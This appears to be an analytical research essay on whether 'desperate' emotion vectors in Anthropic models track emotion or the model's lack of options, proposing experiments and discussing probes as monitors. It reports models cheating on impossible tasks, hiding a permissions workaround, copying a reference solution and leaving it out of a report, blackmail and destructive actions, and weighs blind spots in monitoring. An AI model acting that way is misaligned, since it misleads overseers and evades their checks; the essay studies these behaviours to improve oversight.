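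The last argument, from Peiris, is that any extraction based on human emotion categories will mix emotions with situations, whatever stories the researchers use. The stories Anthropic used to make its vectors do have this problem. The prompt listed "situational context" among the permitted ways to convey an emotion, and a writer asked for a desperate tenant will probably close off the tenant's options. But all 171 emotions shared the same 100 premises, so the "desperate" vector can't simply encode eviction notices. Researchers could separate emotion from situation further by using stories in which desperate people have options and people without options are calm, so the problem is with these stories and not with every possible extraction.

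### Could the emotion reading be wrong?

The best reply to Peiris is that human emotions track situations too, as appraisal theory holds. A desperate person may calm down on finding a way out, even a dishonest one. Someone who wrongly believes they have proved a theorem can be satisfied, because satisfaction depends on what they believe, not on whether they are right. So if the model represented a bad proof as good, we would expect "satisfied" to rise.

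People also hide their emotions, so composed text during cheating doesn't rule out desperation. In Mythos Preview, the emotion expressed in the text poorly predicts the vectors' scores. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances and had language models judge how much emotion the answers expressed. The judges' scores correlated with the vectors' scores at between 0.18 and 0.46, depending on the emotion or dimension. Noise in either measure could explain some of the weakness of these correlations.

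Peiris is right to object that these replies let the emotion reading explain almost any result, which makes it very hard to refute. Under these replies, a high score with frantic text means the model represents desperation, a high score with calm text means the desperation is hidden, and a low score before a harmful act means a different emotion must be responsible.

The situational hypothesis has the same weakness. Anyone who has seen an emotion score rise can redescribe the rise as a change of context. For example, "presenting finished work" became a relevant context only after the score for "satisfied" had risen. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to preregister the contexts and the score they expect in each.

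Appraisal theory suggests a test that could prove the emotion reading wrong. Goldenberg and Gross point out that the same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent. If the vector encodes desperation, its score should differ between two people in the same dead end when only one of them is desperate. If it doesn't, the name is wrong. If the text also describes the calm person's private thoughts, defenders of the name couldn't argue that this person is hiding desperation.

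A similar test applies to the incorrect proof. If other readouts showed that the model represented its proof as flawed when "satisfied" rose, a mistaken belief that the proof was correct could not explain the rise.

### Both tools on the same episode

Peiris proposes running emotion vectors and SAE features on the same transcripts, starting with the two concealment sessions. If the emotion scores are flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the vectors are missing something important. The session about permissions is especially useful because the verbaliser described growing excitement while the model planned its workaround, then purely strategic thinking while it hid what it had done. Peiris expects the emotion scores to go flat during the cover-up if the situational hypothesis is right, and to persist if the model has functional emotions.

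The second prediction doesn't follow from Anthropic's account. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the next few words, so a functional emotion could easily disappear between one phase and the next. The test would show whether emotion vectors can detect concealment, which is very important for monitoring. But it would give little evidence about whether "desperate" is the right name, because under either reading, a model that has already found a way to proceed need not score high on "desperate".

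Peiris also suggests comparing directions. Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors closest to the SAE feature for unsafe and risky code are all unpleasant and agitated, but even the closest have a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Nobody has published the same figures for the concealment features. It would be more informative to measure how much of a feature lies inside the space that all the emotion vectors span together. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length one that span this space, and *d* is a feature's direction, also of length one, the share is

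$$\text{share} = \lVert Q^{\top} d \rVert^2$$

The 171 emotion vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. In a model with 4,608 numbers per vector, such as Gemma 2 27B, a random direction would have on average about 170/4,608 = 3.7% of its squared length within that span. A concealment feature with a share near the equivalent figure for Mythos Preview would be no more connected to the emotion vectors than a random direction is.

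For the episodes of repeated failure, Peiris would check when features related to cheating become active. If they appear before or together with the rise in "desperate", Peiris would conclude that desperation is a correlate of the situation and not a cause of the cheating. But a person can think of cheating early and do it only after becoming desperate, so the order doesn't show whether desperation caused the cheating. The published curves average over 500 or 2,000 tokens, which is too coarse to show which signal came first.

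Using SAE features to represent the situation raises a further difficulty, because a feature name such as "avoiding suspicion" needs validating as much as "desperate" does. Some features also have emotional names. In one training session, a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active when the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete. Comparing emotion vectors with SAE features is therefore not necessarily the same as comparing emotions with situations.

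Anthropic has since combined emotion probes with other tools, though not in the way Peiris proposed. The Mythos Preview card already applied emotion vectors and SAE features to the model's answers about its own circumstances. Features for fake smiles and hidden struggle activated where the model wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it doesn't feel, but they may have activated only because of the topic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 used emotion probes to compare questions about the model's circumstances with messages from distressed users.

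The closest case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran probes, including some for emotions, on transcripts from the model's training. A "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly flagged a session in which the model found a reference solution, copied from it and left this out of its report. Anthropic then read the session with a newer verbaliser, which described the model's justification as an attempt to make the choice look like good engineering.

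This applies an emotion probe and a second tool to the same instance of misbehaviour. But it is only one example, it uses a verbaliser instead of SAE features, and it doesn't compare how the two signals changed over the session. The example also shows that a probe can be useful for reasons its name doesn't suggest, since boredom is not an obvious motive for copying an answer.

### Dead ends without distress, distress without dead ends

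A more direct test of the name would vary the situation and the emotion separately. Researchers would write four versions of each premise by combining two situations with two reactions. For a man who will lose his house unless he signs some papers across the river tonight, they might be:

| | Distress | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| **Dead end** | The last ferry has gone, and the bridge is shut. He runs from car to car, knocking on windows and holding out his watch. | The last ferry has gone, and the bridge is shut. His mind is quiet. He unwraps a sandwich and watches the gulls. |
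| **Way out** | A ferry leaves in ten minutes, and the bridge is open. He runs from car to car, knocking on windows and holding out his watch. | A ferry leaves in ten minutes, and the bridge is open. His mind is quiet. He unwraps a sandwich and watches the gulls. |

Every version would end with the same sentence, such as "He looks at the river again", and the researchers would score only that sentence, so the scored words would be identical across versions. Mentioning the man again should reactivate whatever the model represents about him.

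Let $z_{11}$ be the average standardised score for a dead end with distress, $z_{10}$ for a dead end with calm, $z_{01}$ for a way out with distress, and $z_{00}$ for a way out with calm. The effects of distress and of the dead end are

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z_{11} - z_{10}) + (z_{01} - z_{00})\right], \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z_{11} - z_{01}) + (z_{10} - z_{00})\right]$$

| What the vector encodes | Dead end, distress | Dead end, calm | Way out, distress | Way out, calm |
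|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperation, whatever its cause | High | Low | High | Low |
| Few options left | High | High | Low | Low |
| Some of each | Highest | Middling | Middling | Low |
| Desperation only when the situation warrants it | High | Low | Low | Low |

If the four scores were 2.4, 0.9, 1.7 and 0.2, *E* would be 1.5 and *S* would be 0.7. The vector would respond about twice as strongly to distress as to the dead end. But the writers might have made the distress more vivid than the dead end, so *E* and *S* need to be compared with something else.

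One group of readers would rate how desperate the man is in each version, and another would rate how few options he has. People probably judge a frantic man more desperate when the ferry has really gone, so even a perfect measure of desperation should vary somewhat with the situation. The vector's four scores should follow the desperation ratings if it represents the emotion, and the options ratings if it represents the situation. Researchers should decide in advance how much better one fit must be than the other to favor that interpretation.

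Three additions would rule out other explanations:

- **A false dead end.** The man believes the last ferry has gone, but it is waiting around the corner. A vector for the options he really has should score low, while a vector for desperation should score high if he is frantic. A vector for the options he thinks he has should score high even if he is calm.
- **A different kind of distress.** The man is furious with the ferry company instead of desperate. If this scores as high as desperation, the vector encodes agitation.
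- **A vocabulary baseline.** Frantic gestures could produce the effect of distress without any concept of desperation, so the vector has to beat word counts on the same texts.

Anthropic's Tylenol prompt resembles the "dead end, calm" version, but it concerns fear instead of desperation. The "terrified" score rose even though the user was cheerful. If the "desperate" score also rises in the "dead end, calm" version, that will give the situational reading a good deal of support.

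A second experiment would test the model during its own work by giving it impossible programming tasks. In half the runs, researchers would tell it that reporting the problem counts as success, which gives it an honest way out without changing the code. They would also write the model's earlier replies in either a frantic or a composed tone. If the score and the rate of cheating fall when the model has an honest way out but hardly change with the tone, the shortage of options is the better explanation. Desperation is the better explanation if both are higher after frantic replies than after composed ones.

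The story texts can also supply vectors for steering. The situation vector is the average activity for "dead end, calm" minus the average for "way out, calm". The reaction vector is the average for "way out, distress" minus the average for "way out, calm". The researchers would steer with each vector on the impossible tasks, at strengths that leave the writing equally coherent. If the situation vector increases cheating as much as the "desperate" vector does and the reaction vector doesn't, the cheating comes from how the model represents the situation, and "desperate" is the wrong name for that.

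### What a monitor would catch

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a strong "desperate" score could trigger closer checks or a human review. For detecting cheating on impossible tasks, it hardly matters whether the vector tracks desperation or the situation that provokes it, because developers can measure how many cases the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises.

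The name matters when developers decide what else to rely on the monitor for. "Desperate" suggests an alarm for any model ready to do something extreme, while "few options left" suggests one for a single kind of pressure. The published results support the narrower expectation. In Mythos Preview, negative emotion vectors were less active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought, so an alarm based on them would tend to flag the wrong sessions. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the vectors respond to concealment at all. Peiris worries that simulated crises are another blind spot, citing a study by Kenneth Payne in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations.

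The remedy also depends on which reading is right. If desperation drives the cheating, developers might calm the model. Peiris warns that this could change the model's tone without changing its behaviour, but in Sonnet 4.5 adding "calm" sharply reduced both cheating and blackmail. The greater risk is that calming a model makes it more reckless elsewhere, since "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview. These results come from different models, so developers would need to measure both cheating and destructive actions in the same model before calming it automatically.

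If the shortage of options drives the cheating, the remedy is to change the task by repairing the broken tool or letting the model report that the tests can't be passed. These changes should also help if desperation is the cause, because they remove the reason for the desperation. Anthropic has already used signs of negative emotion during training to find and fix badly framed tasks.
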